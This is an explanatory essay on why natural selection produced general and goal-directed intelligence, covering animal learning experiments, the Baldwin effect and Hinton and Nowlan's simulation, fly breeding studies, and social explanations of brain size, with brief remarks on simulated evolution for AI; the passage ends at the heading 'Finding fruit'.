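# Why evolution produced general, goal-directed intelligence, and whether simulated evolution would

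## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms reproduce become more common over generations. Over more than half a billion years it has produced many animals with nervous systems, and nearly all of them are good at a limited range of things, such as finding certain foods, building one kind of nest or avoiding particular predators. Humans are an exception, because they can prove theorems, fly aircraft and run insurance companies, and none of these activities existed while the human brain was evolving. Biologists and psychologists have long tried to explain how this came about. The answer also matters to computer scientists, because a program can run a version of natural selection, and some researchers have proposed simulated evolution as a route to artificial intelligence.

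Human versatility is puzzling because selection acts only on problems that ancestors faced, and a specialist often handles a familiar problem with fewer resources than a generalist. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* gives an example from Uganda, where chimpanzees often reach a grove of fruit trees to find monkeys already stripping it. The chimpanzees have brains twice the size of the monkeys' and can eat termites or a monkey instead, yet the competition severely limits their numbers. Since a larger brain is not always an advantage, we need to explain why it was one in the human line.

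Why behaviour became general and why it became goal-directed are separate questions, though writers often treat them as one. Narrow competence is skill at a limited set of problems that a lineage has met repeatedly, and it carries over little to new ones. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems of many kinds, including kinds that the ancestors never met, and it comes in degrees. Behaviour is goal-directed when an animal acts because of the outcome it expects and how much it values that outcome at the time, so the behaviour changes when the expectation or the value changes.

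### Goals and habits

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing in order to get the food. Or past rewards may have tied the sight of the lever to the movement of pressing, so that the rat now presses whenever it sees the lever, regardless of what follows. Watching the rat press cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict that it will press. The outcome-devaluation test can distinguish them by changing how much the food is worth to the rat in a procedure that does not involve pressing.

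Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then conditioned one group to dislike the food they had worked for, and a control group to dislike the free food. (The usual method is to follow the food with an injection that makes the animal sick.) Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but gave them no food. The rats that had learned to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than the controls.

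The control group had also acquired an aversion, and a later check confirmed that it was about as strong, so a general upset cannot explain the result. The rats also could not have learned during the test that the lever now produced something unpleasant, because pressing it produced nothing. To press less, they had to combine two things they had learned on separate occasions: that pressing produces this food, and that this food is no longer worth having. In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, De Wit and Dickinson (2009) connect this kind of learning with the everyday explanation of human action by belief and desire.

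The same test identifies habits. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that, after long practice, keep pressing a lever even though they would refuse the pellet if offered it. The amount of practice does not alone determine whether pressing becomes a habit. In one common procedure, about 360 rewarded presses can create a habit, but in another, where rats could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone, pressing was still goal-directed after roughly 1,054. Predictability seems to account for much of the difference. Pressing became a habit when rats could earn a pellet in every tone, but stayed goal-directed when they could earn one in only half of the tones. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once its result becomes predictable, though the effect disappeared when the cue was the lever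 itself sliding into the box. Goal-directedness therefore describes a behaviour at a particular time, since a rat's pressing can be goal-directed early in training and habitual later.

The test doesn't require an animal to be clever about anything else. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets* (Mizunami, 2021) reviews experiments in which thirsty crickets learned to associate an odour with water. After four pairings, crickets that had since drunk their fill showed no significant preference for the odour, but after four pairings a day for three days, they preferred it even when full. This evidence covers only half of the definition of goal-directed behaviour, because the crickets learned that a smell predicts water, not that their own action produces it. Still, an animal can evidently be sensitive to an outcome's current value without having a brain that can take up any problem.

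In principle, a learner could also be general without being goal-directed. Theorists of learning distinguish *model-free* learners, which store how well each action has worked in each situation, from *model-based* learners, which have a map of what leads to what. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* explains that a model-based learner combines the map's predictions with separate information about what the outcomes are worth now. According to *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, a model-free learner chooses by long-run value and takes no account of its current needs. With enough capacity and enough varied experience, a model-free learner might pick up skills in a wide range of fields, but every skill would look like a habit under the devaluation test. It is doubtful whether it could cope with really new problems, because working out an untried course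 of action seems to require some kind of model. The two properties therefore probably support each other in practice, but explaining one does not automatically explain the other.

### A difference of degree

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the most popular illustration of the view that all animals have narrow intelligence and people have general intelligence. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in 1963, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made it famous. A wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes inside to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she pulls it back to the threshold and inspects again. One wasp did this forty times in a row. In this telling, the wasp's behaviour looks purposeful but is a fixed routine.

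In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879, described a second colony of the same species whose wasps took the cricket straight in after a few attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham then tested a related wasp, which dropped the routine after four repetitions on some days and seven on another. Jane Brockmann ran a more systematic test on 31 wasps, published in 1985. Twelve repeated the visit all fifteen times that she moved the prey, ten broke out of the loop, and the remaining nine gave up searching or did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann suggested that wasps repeat the visit because prey easily gets stuck in the nest if the wasp pulls it in backwards.

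Keijzer is right to criticize the anecdote as people usually tell it, but his criticism does not show that the wasp is a generalist. Twelve wasps did repeat the routine fifteen times, and the flexible ones often needed several failures before they changed one small part of it. The work of the ethologist Gerard Baerends, which Keijzer also describes, is a better guide to what such an animal can do. Baerends found that a digger wasp of another species looks after several nests at once, inspects each of them, and remembers into the next day how much food each one needs. Her memory is impressive, but it is still a narrow ability that serves a problem her ancestors faced every season.

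Bumblebees go somewhat further. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017) had bees move a small ball to a marked place for a reward. Bees that watched a live or model bee do it learned better than bees that saw a hidden magnet move the ball, or saw no demonstration. They also improved on what they had watched, using the ball closest to the target, even if it had a different colour, when the demonstrator had moved one a long distance. The movement may be less novel than it looks. Dave Goulson, who studies bumblebees at the University of Sussex, pointed out in Science News' *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal* that bees drag nesting material while walking backwards, as they did with the balls. *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic* also reports that bees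 sometimes solve apparently abstract tasks by simpler means. Still, these bees learned within one lifetime to earn sugar by moving a ball, which none of their ancestors had done.

Bumblebees' flexibility has a fairly clear limit at about the point where a task requires a step that brings no reward by itself. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a box that a bee could open only by pushing a blue tab aside, for no reward, and then pushing a red tab to uncover sugar water. Three colonies without a trained bee had access to the box for 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened it. Even the bees being trained as demonstrators would not touch the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward beneath it. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator learned the whole sequence, so bees can apparently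 learn from one another something they cannot work out alone.

Humans lie much further along the same scale. In a 2024 paper, summarised in Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, the psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argue that people do better than other animals on virtually all the simple tasks they reviewed, and that a general increase in the capacity to handle information explains the gap. Their mathematical results show that small differences in memory capacity can lead to large differences in ability. The essay in Scientific American argues that a purely quantitative explanation is incomplete and proposes instead a specialised facility for putting things in sequence, with language as its main product. Even in language, the observable difference has intermediate cases. According to the essay, the bonobo Kanzi could interpret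 new sentences about as well as a child of two and a half.

### Selection as search

Natural selection works in three steps. Individuals differ (variation). Offspring resemble their parents, because parents pass on copies of their genes (inheritance). Some individuals leave more offspring than others because of their differences (differential reproduction). Changes accumulate only when all three steps occur. Flowing water that carries away sand and leaves pebbles is also a kind of selection, in an example from Scientific American, but pebbles don't reproduce, so the sorting doesn't build on itself over generations. With all three steps, each generation consists of variations on whatever succeeded in the last one, which is why people describe selection as a search through possible organisms.

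In the simplest case, in which each offspring copies a single parent, a variant's share of the next generation is *p* × *w* / *W*. Here *p* is the variant's current share of the population, *w* is the average number of offspring its carriers leave (their fitness), and *W* is the average for the whole population. A variant that starts in one individual in a thousand and has a one per cent fitness advantage over the alternative will reach half of a large population in about 700 generations. The formula includes only present fitness, so a mutation that would be very useful in a thousand generations but lowers its carriers' fitness today has a *w* below *W* and becomes rarer.

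Natural selection has no foresight. Mutations do not arise because an organism needs them, and selection does not preserve a worse design for the sake of a better one later. Harmless or slightly harmful variants can still spread by chance, especially in small populations, and a part that evolved for one purpose can come to serve another. But an account of how intelligence evolved generally has to show that each step benefited the animals in which it occurred, or that it came with another change that did.

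A computer program can carry out the same steps. Suppose a programmer wants a simulated creature that walks. The program begins with a hundred random lists of numbers, each of which fixes how one creature moves its joints. It runs every creature for a minute, measures how far it travelled, and replaces the worse half with copies of the better half, changing a few numbers in the copies at random. It then repeats the process. Fitness in a simulation is whatever determines which individuals the program copies, which in this case is distance travelled. This method is closer to artificial selection, in which a breeder chooses the parents by a measured trait, than to natural selection, in which nobody chooses them. Other programs assign no score and let creatures survive and reproduce, or fail to, in a simulated world.

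Often the numbers describe a neural network, a program that loosely imitates a brain. Each of its many simple units adds up its inputs, counting some more heavily than others, and sends on a signal that depends on the total. The network's weights are the numbers that set how heavily each input counts, and they largely determine what the network does. Neuroevolution uses simulated evolution to find the weights or the layout. Reinforcement learning is another way to set the weights. An agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the actions that led to more reward. An agent trained this way does not necessarily want the reward, because rewards can build a habit as well as a goal, as experiments with rats show.

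Evolution and learning form two nested loops. The outer loop is change across generations, or across training updates in a program. The inner loop is learning within one lifetime, or within one episode of a simulation. In bumblebees, the outer loop produced a brain over millions of years, and the inner loop let a bee with that brain learn to move a ball to a target in a few sessions. A neural network can also have an inner loop if it stores what has happened in the episode and uses it to act while its weights stay fixed.

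General intelligence depends largely on the inner loop, because no inherited routine can contain the answer to a problem that an animal's ancestors never met. Much of the biological puzzle is therefore why the outer loop produced such a powerful inner loop in one lineage and modest ones in most others. An animal's goals in the inner loop also need not match what the outer loop selects for. For example, the rat works for food and has no notion of leaving descendants.

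### Could it, would it, and at what price

The question of whether simulated evolution would yield general intelligence may mean whether evolution could produce it again, whether it usually would, or whether anyone would have the computing power to run the process for long enough. These questions need different evidence. The existence of humans is strong evidence that evolution could, provided that a computer can reproduce whatever mattered in the original process. It is weak evidence that evolution usually would, because the beings who think about the question will be living where evolution succeeded, whether it succeeds on every suitable planet or on one in a billion. Better evidence of how often it succeeds has to come from elsewhere, such as the separately evolved cleverness of octopuses and crows. Whether anyone could run the process for long enough depends on how many calculations a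 run would take and how much of nature a programmer could leave out.

A simple formula connects whether evolution could produce general intelligence, whether it usually would, and how much computation that would take. If a run uses an amount of computation *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of other runs, then the expected computation for one success is *C* / *p*. Evolution could succeed if *p* is above zero, and usually would if *p* is close to one. The expected total is close to *C* only if *p* is close to one. If *p* is one in a million, the total is a million times *C*. People sometimes overlook this when they estimate *C* from the history of life on Earth and treat it as the computation needed to produce general intelligence.

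A programmer need not use nature's values for *p* and *C*, and might raise *p* or lower *C* by choosing the environment and the score to favour the result they want, as breeders do. The calculation has to be done separately for general intelligence and for goal-directed behaviour, since a simulation might well produce one without the other.

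## When selection favours learning over instinct, from Baldwin to breeding experiments

An animal can inherit a useful behaviour, as a digger wasp inherits her routine of inspecting the nest, or learn one, as a bumblebee learns to move a ball for sugar. Learning lets an animal deal with situations its ancestors never met, but it takes time, involves mistakes, and requires the animal to grow and feed the nervous tissue that does the learning, while an instinct works the first time. Selection should therefore favour learning only under certain conditions, which biologists have tried to identify through theory and breeding experiments.

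### How learning can steer evolution

In the 1890s many biologists still held Lamarck's view that offspring inherit the habits their parents acquired. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin (1896), in *A New Factor in Evolution*, argued that learning could shape evolution without such inheritance. He imagined animals that hold objects with the thumb and fingers on the same side. Under pressure, some of them discover the opposed grip that humans use, which is so useful that all the young that fail to adopt it die. Those able to learn or imitate the grip survive and breed, and over many generations chance variation can produce animals that need less and less learning to use it. Eventually the grip may become an instinct, although no animal inherited what its parents had learned. Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Fairfield Osborn proposed similar ideas in the same year, and since the 1950s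 biologists have called this the Baldwin effect.

The psychologist James McKeen Cattell objected, in his *Review of "A New Factor in Evolution" by James Mark Baldwin*, that the factor was not new. If the capacity to adapt is itself an inborn variation, evolution still depends on chance variation and natural selection. Cattell was right, but Baldwin's claim that learning influences the direction of evolution still holds, because what animals learn affects which inborn variations are useful. A more serious difficulty, in Baldwin's own example, is that if animals that learn the grip do as well as animals born with it, the instinct brings no advantage. Baldwin accepted that the instinct might be delayed indefinitely. So learning might speed evolution up by keeping animals alive, or slow it down by making inborn differences matter less.

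In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, the computer scientists Hinton and Nowlan (1987) built a small simulation to test how large the effect could be. Each creature has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene can set its connection correctly, set it wrongly, or leave it as a switch for the creature to set by learning. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible networks is useful, and a network with 19 correct connections is worth no more than a network with none. Selection normally makes progress by accumulating small improvements, but here there are none. A creature learns by trying random settings of its switches, and it keeps the right combination if it finds it.

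Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, reran Hinton and Nowlan's simulation and worked out why it behaves as it does. Each generation has 1,000 creatures, and each creature has 1,000 guesses. At the start, each of a creature's 20 genes has a one in four chance of being right, a one in four chance of being wrong and an even chance of being learnable. A single wrong gene makes success impossible, and the chance that a random creature has none is 0.75²⁰, or about three in a thousand. A creature with ten learnable genes has 1,024 combinations to try, and 1,000 guesses will find the right one about 62 per cent of the time. Belew multiplies the two figures and expects about two successes per generation. This is somewhat too high, because creatures without a wrong gene have about 13 learnable genes on average, not ten, and allowing for that gives roughly one success every two generations.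 If genes could only be right or wrong, 1,000 random creatures per generation would include the right one only about once in a thousand generations, and Hinton and Nowlan's simulation never solved the problem without learning.

Finding the solution once would not be enough, because a creature with 20 correct genes that mates with an ordinary one will usually have offspring with some wrong genes. Selection has to favour creatures that are close to the solution, and learning makes this possible. If a creature succeeds after *g* guesses, its fitness is 1 + 19 × (1,000 − *g*)/1,000, which runs from 1 for a creature that never succeeds to 20 for one that succeeds at once. For creatures with no wrong genes, this formula gives the following average fitness values.

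| Learnable genes (all others right) | Average guesses used | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 985 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 887 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 639 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 251 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 19.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 20.0 |

Without learning, every creature except the perfect one would have a fitness of 1, and the perfect one would be an isolated spike. Learning turns that spike into the top of a slope, because each gene that changes from learnable to right lets the creature succeed sooner and leave more offspring. The Baldwin effect appears here because the offspring start with more of the answer in their genes, even though they don't inherit what their parent learned and have to guess the rest.

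The slope also explains why the trait becomes only partly innate. Near the top it is almost flat, because a creature with two switches needs only about four guesses, which hardly lowers its fitness. In Belew's run the wrong genes disappeared, and the population settled at about 70 per cent right genes and 30 per cent learnable ones and stayed there for 500 generations. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, reports a split closer to 55 and 45. Weak selection is probably not the whole explanation, because going from six switches to five still raises fitness by 3.2 per cent, which ought to be enough for selection to act on in a population of 1,000. The simulation also has no mutation, so if the learnable form of a gene takes over by chance, the right form cannot return. Inman Harvey argued in 1993 that this is why many of the genes stay learnable.

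How much this matters in nature depends on whether evolution would have a gradual slope to follow if animals did not learn. Hinton and Nowlan chose an extreme problem, and they say the effect is of little interest to biologists who think natural problems already offer such slopes. Learning is also not the only way to create a slope. Houghton put creatures that could not learn into groups of four, and let a group succeed if, for each of the 20 properties, at least one member had the right gene. The average number of right genes rose quickly to 16.

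The model also assumes that a creature can recognise the right network when it finds it. Hinton and Nowlan conclude from this that some traits now inborn may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors reached by trial and error.

### When learning pays

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the best network never changes. Learning helps the population find it, and then selection replaces most of the learning with instinct. They point out that the more common argument for learning is that some features of the world are unpredictable, so genes cannot specify the right response in advance.

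But unpredictability can also make learning useless. *On the Evolution of Learning* explains that if the past holds no information about the future, an animal gains nothing from the resources it puts into being able to learn. If the world never changes, an instinct does the same job with fewer resources. The biologist David Stephens resolved this in 1991 by separating change between generations from change within a lifetime. Selection favours learning when an individual's early experience predicts what it will meet later, but the best action differs between its own generation and its parents'.

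Suppose, for example, that an insect lays ten eggs, one at a time, on red or yellow fruit. In each valley one colour is safe and the other kills the eggs, and the safe colour doesn't change during the insect's life. Its offspring scatter to other valleys, where the safe colour may be different. An insect with a fixed preference for red lays all its eggs on red fruit. If red is safe in a fraction *f* of valleys, it has 10*f* surviving offspring on average.

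A learner lays its first egg at random, which gives half a survivor on average. It tastes the fruit as it does so, and lays the other nine eggs on whichever colour the taste indicates. If the taste is correct with probability *r*, those nine eggs add 9*r* expected survivors. Suppose that growing the nervous tissue for learning uses resources worth one offspring. The learner's total is then 0.5 + 9*r* − 1, or 9*r* − 0.5.

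Suppose the taste is perfectly reliable (*r* = 1) and red is safe in 95 per cent of valleys (*f* = 0.95). The fixed insect has 9.5 surviving offspring and the learner 8.5, so selection favours instinct. If only *f* changes, falling to 0.6, the fixed insect has 6 while the learner still has 8.5, so selection favours learning. But if *f* stays at 0.6 and the taste is no better than a coin toss (*r* = 0.5), the learner has only 4 and selection favours instinct again. With *f* at 0.6, selection favours learning only if the taste is right more than about 72 per cent of the time.

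The example uses averages because the offspring spread across many valleys. If every valley changed at once, a single bad generation would wipe out the insects with the fixed preference, and comparing averages would understate the advantage of learning.

*Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) describes a consensus that both the predictability and the timescale of change matter. The paper also explains that this is hard to test by comparing living species, because doing so requires assumptions about past environments, which are often unknowable. Breeding experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides what each generation faces.

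### Breeding rats and flies that learn better

The best-known breeding experiment of this kind began in the 1920s, long before Stephens's theory. Robert Tryon, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, ran 142 rats through a maze with 17 choice points and counted their wrong turns. He mated the rats that made the fewest errors with one another, did the same with those that made the most, and repeated this each generation. By the seventh generation, the error counts of the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" lines barely overlapped, and further selection added little.

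In 1949 Lloyd Searle gave rats from both of Tryon's lines a range of other tests and found no evidence that they differed in learning capacity itself. The bright rats were strongly motivated by food, which was the reward in Tryon's maze. The dull rats cared less about food and were afraid of the maze's mechanical parts, but they were at least as motivated as other rats when the task was to escape from water. Tryon had selected for few errors in one maze, so any trait that reduced errors there, including appetite and calm, could have contributed to the difference between the lines.

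Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, accepts Tryon's result as evidence that animals carry inherited variation in learning, but points out another limitation. If experimenters choose which animals breed by learning score alone, better learners will spread however much their ability harms them in other ways. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, therefore designed an experiment in which learning could benefit flies only by helping them leave more offspring.

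The researchers kept eight experimental and eight control populations, with 150 adult flies in each generation. For three hours the flies could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained quinine, a substance flies avoid. The researchers then offered fresh jellies without quinine for two more periods of three hours. They bred the next generation from eggs laid in the last period on the fruit that had been free of quinine at the start. The quinine was in the pineapple in odd-numbered generations and in the orange in even-numbered ones, so an inborn preference for either fruit would have been wrong in half the generations. The control flies were never exposed to quinine. These conditions are close to those under which Stephens's theory predicts that selection will favour learning, because a fly's early experience reliably indicated the right choice for its own lifetime, but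 the right choice changed in every generation.

From about generation 15, after roughly seven months of selection, the experimental flies clearly avoided the fruit that had contained quinine hours earlier. Mery and Kawecki found that the flies had evolved both faster learning and better memory. They could also rule out some of the alternative explanations that had complicated the rat experiment. Flies laid fewer than 2 per cent of their eggs on quinine from the first generation onwards, so they had not simply become more sensitive to it. They were also no better at telling the two fruits apart.

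In another of Mery's experiments, the best medium stayed the same in every generation. According to the simple theory this should have favoured instinct, but learning ability improved. One possible reason is that the flies, unlike the fixed insect in the valley example, did not start with the right instinct, so learning could make up for a poor inborn preference until a better one evolved. The experiment is also one of very few direct tests of the Baldwin effect. Learning sped up the evolution of the inborn preference in some conditions and slowed it in others. Mery proposes that learning speeds up this evolution when it increases the differences in reproduction between flies with better and worse inborn preferences, and slows it when it reduces them. This would reconcile Hinton and Nowlan's result with the difficulty in Baldwin's example. In the simulation, partly correct genes gave no advantage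 until learning was added, whereas in Baldwin's example an animal that learned the grip could do as well as one born with it.

Selection for learning doesn't always work. Hamlin, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, trained flies to associate one of two smells with sugar and let them choose between the smells in a Y-shaped maze. Only flies that chose correctly both straight after training and four hours later could breed. The average learning score was 0.522 at generation 4 and 0.521 at generation 10. The flies' climbing, which they needed to leave the starting chamber, did change.

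The equation breeders use to estimate the response to selection helps explain the failure. It is *R* = *h*² × *S*, where *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average and *h*², the heritability, is the share of the variation that offspring can inherit. Hamlin and colleagues put the heritability of learning in their maze at 0.069 and that of climbing, in the same test, at 0.61. At most about 7 per cent of the parents' advantage in learning would therefore reach the next generation. That advantage was probably small, because most of the parents had probably passed by luck. A fly that chose at random would score 0.5 and would pass both tests a quarter of the time.

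A similar method worked in the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes females that laid eggs on hosts against a blue or yellow background and, a day later, chose between the two colours. The researchers bred only from those that chose the colour they had trained on. Learning improved in all four selected lines within ten generations and showed no consistent change in the four control lines. It seems that selection can improve learning ability within ten or fifteen generations, provided that the test distinguishes good learners from lucky or energetic animals.

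### What better learning costs

If better learning evolves so quickly in the laboratory, wild flies must already have had the necessary variation, so why had selection not used it up? An obvious possibility is that being better at learning also puts flies at a disadvantage. Mery found that larvae from his selected lines did worse in competition than control larvae. This happened whether or not they ever learned anything, so the disadvantage seems to come from having the ability rather than from using it.

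Using the ability to learn has its own drawbacks. In another experiment, Mery gave some flies a learning task every day and kept others in similar conditions with nothing to learn. The flies that had to learn repeatedly laid fewer eggs and became worse at learning. This adds a condition to the theory. If an environment changes too often within a lifetime, learning might reduce reproduction too much for selection to favour it, even if each new lesson is reliable.

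Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Ability and Longevity*, found that a shorter life was the strongest side effect of selection for learning. They also tested flies from populations selected for long life. These flies learned almost 40 per cent less well when young, although the difference disappeared with age. Because the trade-off appeared in both experiments, the short lives of the good learners are less likely to have been an accident of one breeding programme. But the size of the trade-off probably varies between species and kinds of learning. *What are the costs of learning?* examined the selected wasps and found only modest trade-offs.

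### Does selection on one task produce general ability?

The most important question for the evolution of general intelligence is whether selection on one task also improves others. Searle found that it mostly did not in Tryon's rats. The flies that Mery and Kawecki bred were more encouraging, since they also learned better with fruit media they had never encountered during selection. The improvement reportedly extended to several other learning tasks in unpublished tests. But learning to avoid one new food is similar to learning to avoid another, and better memory for tastes and smells alone might explain the published result.

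There is also evidence that selection can make learning more specialised. Rats readily learn to avoid a sweet taste that is followed by sickness, but not one that is followed by an electric shock to the feet. Psychologists call such biases prepared learning, and usually explain them by what reliably signalled danger in the species' past. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens tested this kind of explanation in two experiments on flies. One, reported in 2009, varied both how reliable a fly's experience was and how predictable the best choice was from one generation to the next. After 30 generations, selection had favoured learning under some patterns of change and acted against it under others, as the theory predicts.

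In the second experiment, Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, paired quinine with colours or with smells and varied how reliable each pairing was. After 40 generations, flies from populations in which smell had been reliable and colour had not were better at learning about smells and worse at learning about colours. *Origins of Knowledge* cites this as support for the view that reliable associations in a species' past shape what it learns easily. The result also counts against the idea that selection raises or lowers learning ability as a whole, because one kind of learning improved while another declined in the same flies. Dunlap's laboratory tested how far learning generalised in some of its evolved flies, but it lost the populations during the pandemic shutdown, and Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition* describes the team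 as still working through the data.

Selecting for a larger brain might produce a more general improvement than selecting for success at a task. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues, who published their first results in 2013, bred guppies for large or small brains relative to body size. After two generations, the lines differed in brain size by about 9 per cent. Large-brained females did better at a task in which the number of symbols on a card indicated where food was. The large-brained lines also had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced 19 per cent fewer offspring in their first brood, which fits with the fact that brain tissue uses a lot of energy.

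Susan Healy and Candy Rowe soon questioned whether the number task showed better cognition. In 2018 Séverine Buechel and colleagues trained females to choose one of two colours for food, and the large-brained fish learned this no better than the small-brained ones. When the researchers switched the rewarded colour, however, the large-brained females adapted better. Males from the large-brained lines were also better at finding their way through a maze to a female. Advantages in several different tasks would fit the idea that a larger brain helps with learning in general, but these studies used fish from the same breeding programme, so they do not independently replicate the original selection. The lack of any advantage in the simple colour task also suggests that the benefit depends on the task.

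Breeders have therefore improved learning quickly, but they have not yet shown that selection on one task gives an animal the ability to solve very different kinds of problems. Perhaps that is because their experiments hardly rewarded such an ability. A fly that only has to remember which jelly was bitter gains nothing from being able to solve other problems, and any extra ability may come with weaker larvae or a shorter life. A fairer test would reward the same animals for solving many unrelated problems, and change the problems too often for selection to improve the animals at each one separately.

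## Social life, foraging and the cost of brains as explanations since 1966

No breeder has yet selected one line of animals for solving many unrelated problems, but something in the history of primates, especially humans, may have had that effect. Biologists have looked for it in social life, the search for food and changing climates. They have also studied the disadvantages of a large brain. Social life, hidden food and bad winters are common but high intelligence is rare, so something must usually keep it from evolving.

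Nearly all the evidence is about brain size, because researchers can measure the skulls of hundreds of species, including extinct ones, but cannot give them all the same intelligence test.

### What brain size can show

Brain weight alone is a poor guide to intelligence. According to Scientific American's *Animal Intelligence and the Evolution of the Human Mind*, a sperm whale's brain weighs eight or nine kilograms and a human's 1.4, and ravens are cleverer than cows despite having smaller brains. Brain weight as a share of body weight is no better a guide, since shrews rank near the top.

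Most researchers therefore compare a species' brain with the average for animals of its body size. Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, fitted a line to data from 2,062 bird species and found that brain weight is roughly proportional to body weight to the power of 0.59. A bird ten times as heavy as another would therefore be expected to have a brain about four times as heavy. A species' relative brain size is how far it lies above or below the line. The encephalization quotient is the ratio of a species' actual brain size to the size expected for its body. Humans have the highest quotient of any mammal, at seven or eight, but gibbons and some capuchin monkeys have higher quotients than chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees are more intelligent.

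Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two tests of self-control to 567 animals of 36 species and compared the scores with brain size. In one test, an animal had to reach around a transparent tube to get the food inside, instead of grabbing straight at it. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* notes that absolute brain size predicted the scores, but relative brain size, which most evolutionary comparisons use, was not strongly linked to them. *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human relative about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, is one awkward case for linking brain size to behaviour. Its brain was around 430 cubic centimetres, about as large as a great ape's, yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits it with sophisticated tools.

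Brain size shows how much of its resources a lineage devotes to nervous tissue, and large differences in it probably reflect some difference in ability. It cannot show whether the extra tissue supports one skill or many, and it is no evidence of whether behaviour is goal-directed. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) explain in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that correlations with brain size also leave the direction of causation open. If large-brained species live in larger groups, group life may have selected for larger brains, or brains that grew for some other reason may have made larger groups possible.

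### Rivals who also improve

The primatologist Alison Jolly argued in 1966 that social life came before primate intelligence and helped to shape it. She had watched wild lemurs in Madagascar, which live in groups much like those of monkeys but are much worse at learning about objects. Ten years later the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey pointed out that apes solve laboratory problems that seem much harder than getting food in the forest. He suggested that the hard problems in their lives came from dealing with one another.

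Competing with companions gets harder as a species becomes cleverer, unlike cracking nuts. Once monkeys can open a nut easily, they have little to gain from further improvement. But a rival's offspring inherit whatever made the rival successful, so each generation faces cleverer opponents than the last. A small calculation shows why this arms race can continue even when nobody benefits.

Suppose an animal has *x* grams more brain than its ancestors, and the average in its group is *X* grams more. It leaves 10 + 0.2(*x* − *X*) − 0.005*x*² offspring, where the second term is what it gains at the expense of less clever rivals and the third is what it loses by maintaining the extra tissue. When nobody has any extra brain, everyone leaves 10 offspring, and a mutant with 20 extra grams leaves 12, so its genes spread. Once everyone has 20 extra grams, nobody has an advantage and everyone leaves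 8. An animal that went back to the old brain would leave only 6, so the group cannot return. Brains will not grow further either, since a mutant with 30 extra grams would leave only 7.5. Growth stops where another gram would lose an animal as many offspring as it gains, which could be well short of a human brain.

Social life also fits the conditions under which selection favours learning over instinct. An animal deals with different individuals from those its parents dealt with, but its companions stay much the same from month to month, so it benefits from learning which are aggressive and which return favours.

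In the 1990s the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primates living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. The neocortex is the brain's outer part and handles much of perception and planning. The mental demands of social life could rise steeply with group size. A group of 5 contains 10 pairs of animals and a group of 50 contains 1,225, and a monkey has to keep track of many of these pairs to predict who will side with whom.

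The correlation has not held up consistently. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared primates using more species and newer family trees, and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Mark Grabowski and colleagues concluded in 2023 that both matter. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (Sayol, Maspons and colleagues, 2016) found no link between birds' relative brain size and any of three measures of sociality, although it acknowledges that these measures may have missed important aspects of birds' social lives.

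Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, defend the social explanation. They cite analyses across mammals in which fruit-eating has no relationship with brain size after researchers control for group size. They also suggest that larger groups may need a richer diet because group life takes energy. If so, diet and group size would be parts of the same change, and a statistical comparison could not show which one drove it. That seems fair, but it also weakens Dunbar's original correlation as evidence for the social explanation.

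Fossils do not settle which explanation is right either. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) found that hominin brain size increased mainly within species, rather than through larger-brained species replacing smaller-brained ones. An arms race between members of a species would produce this pattern, but so would almost any steady pressure on individuals.

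### Finding fruit

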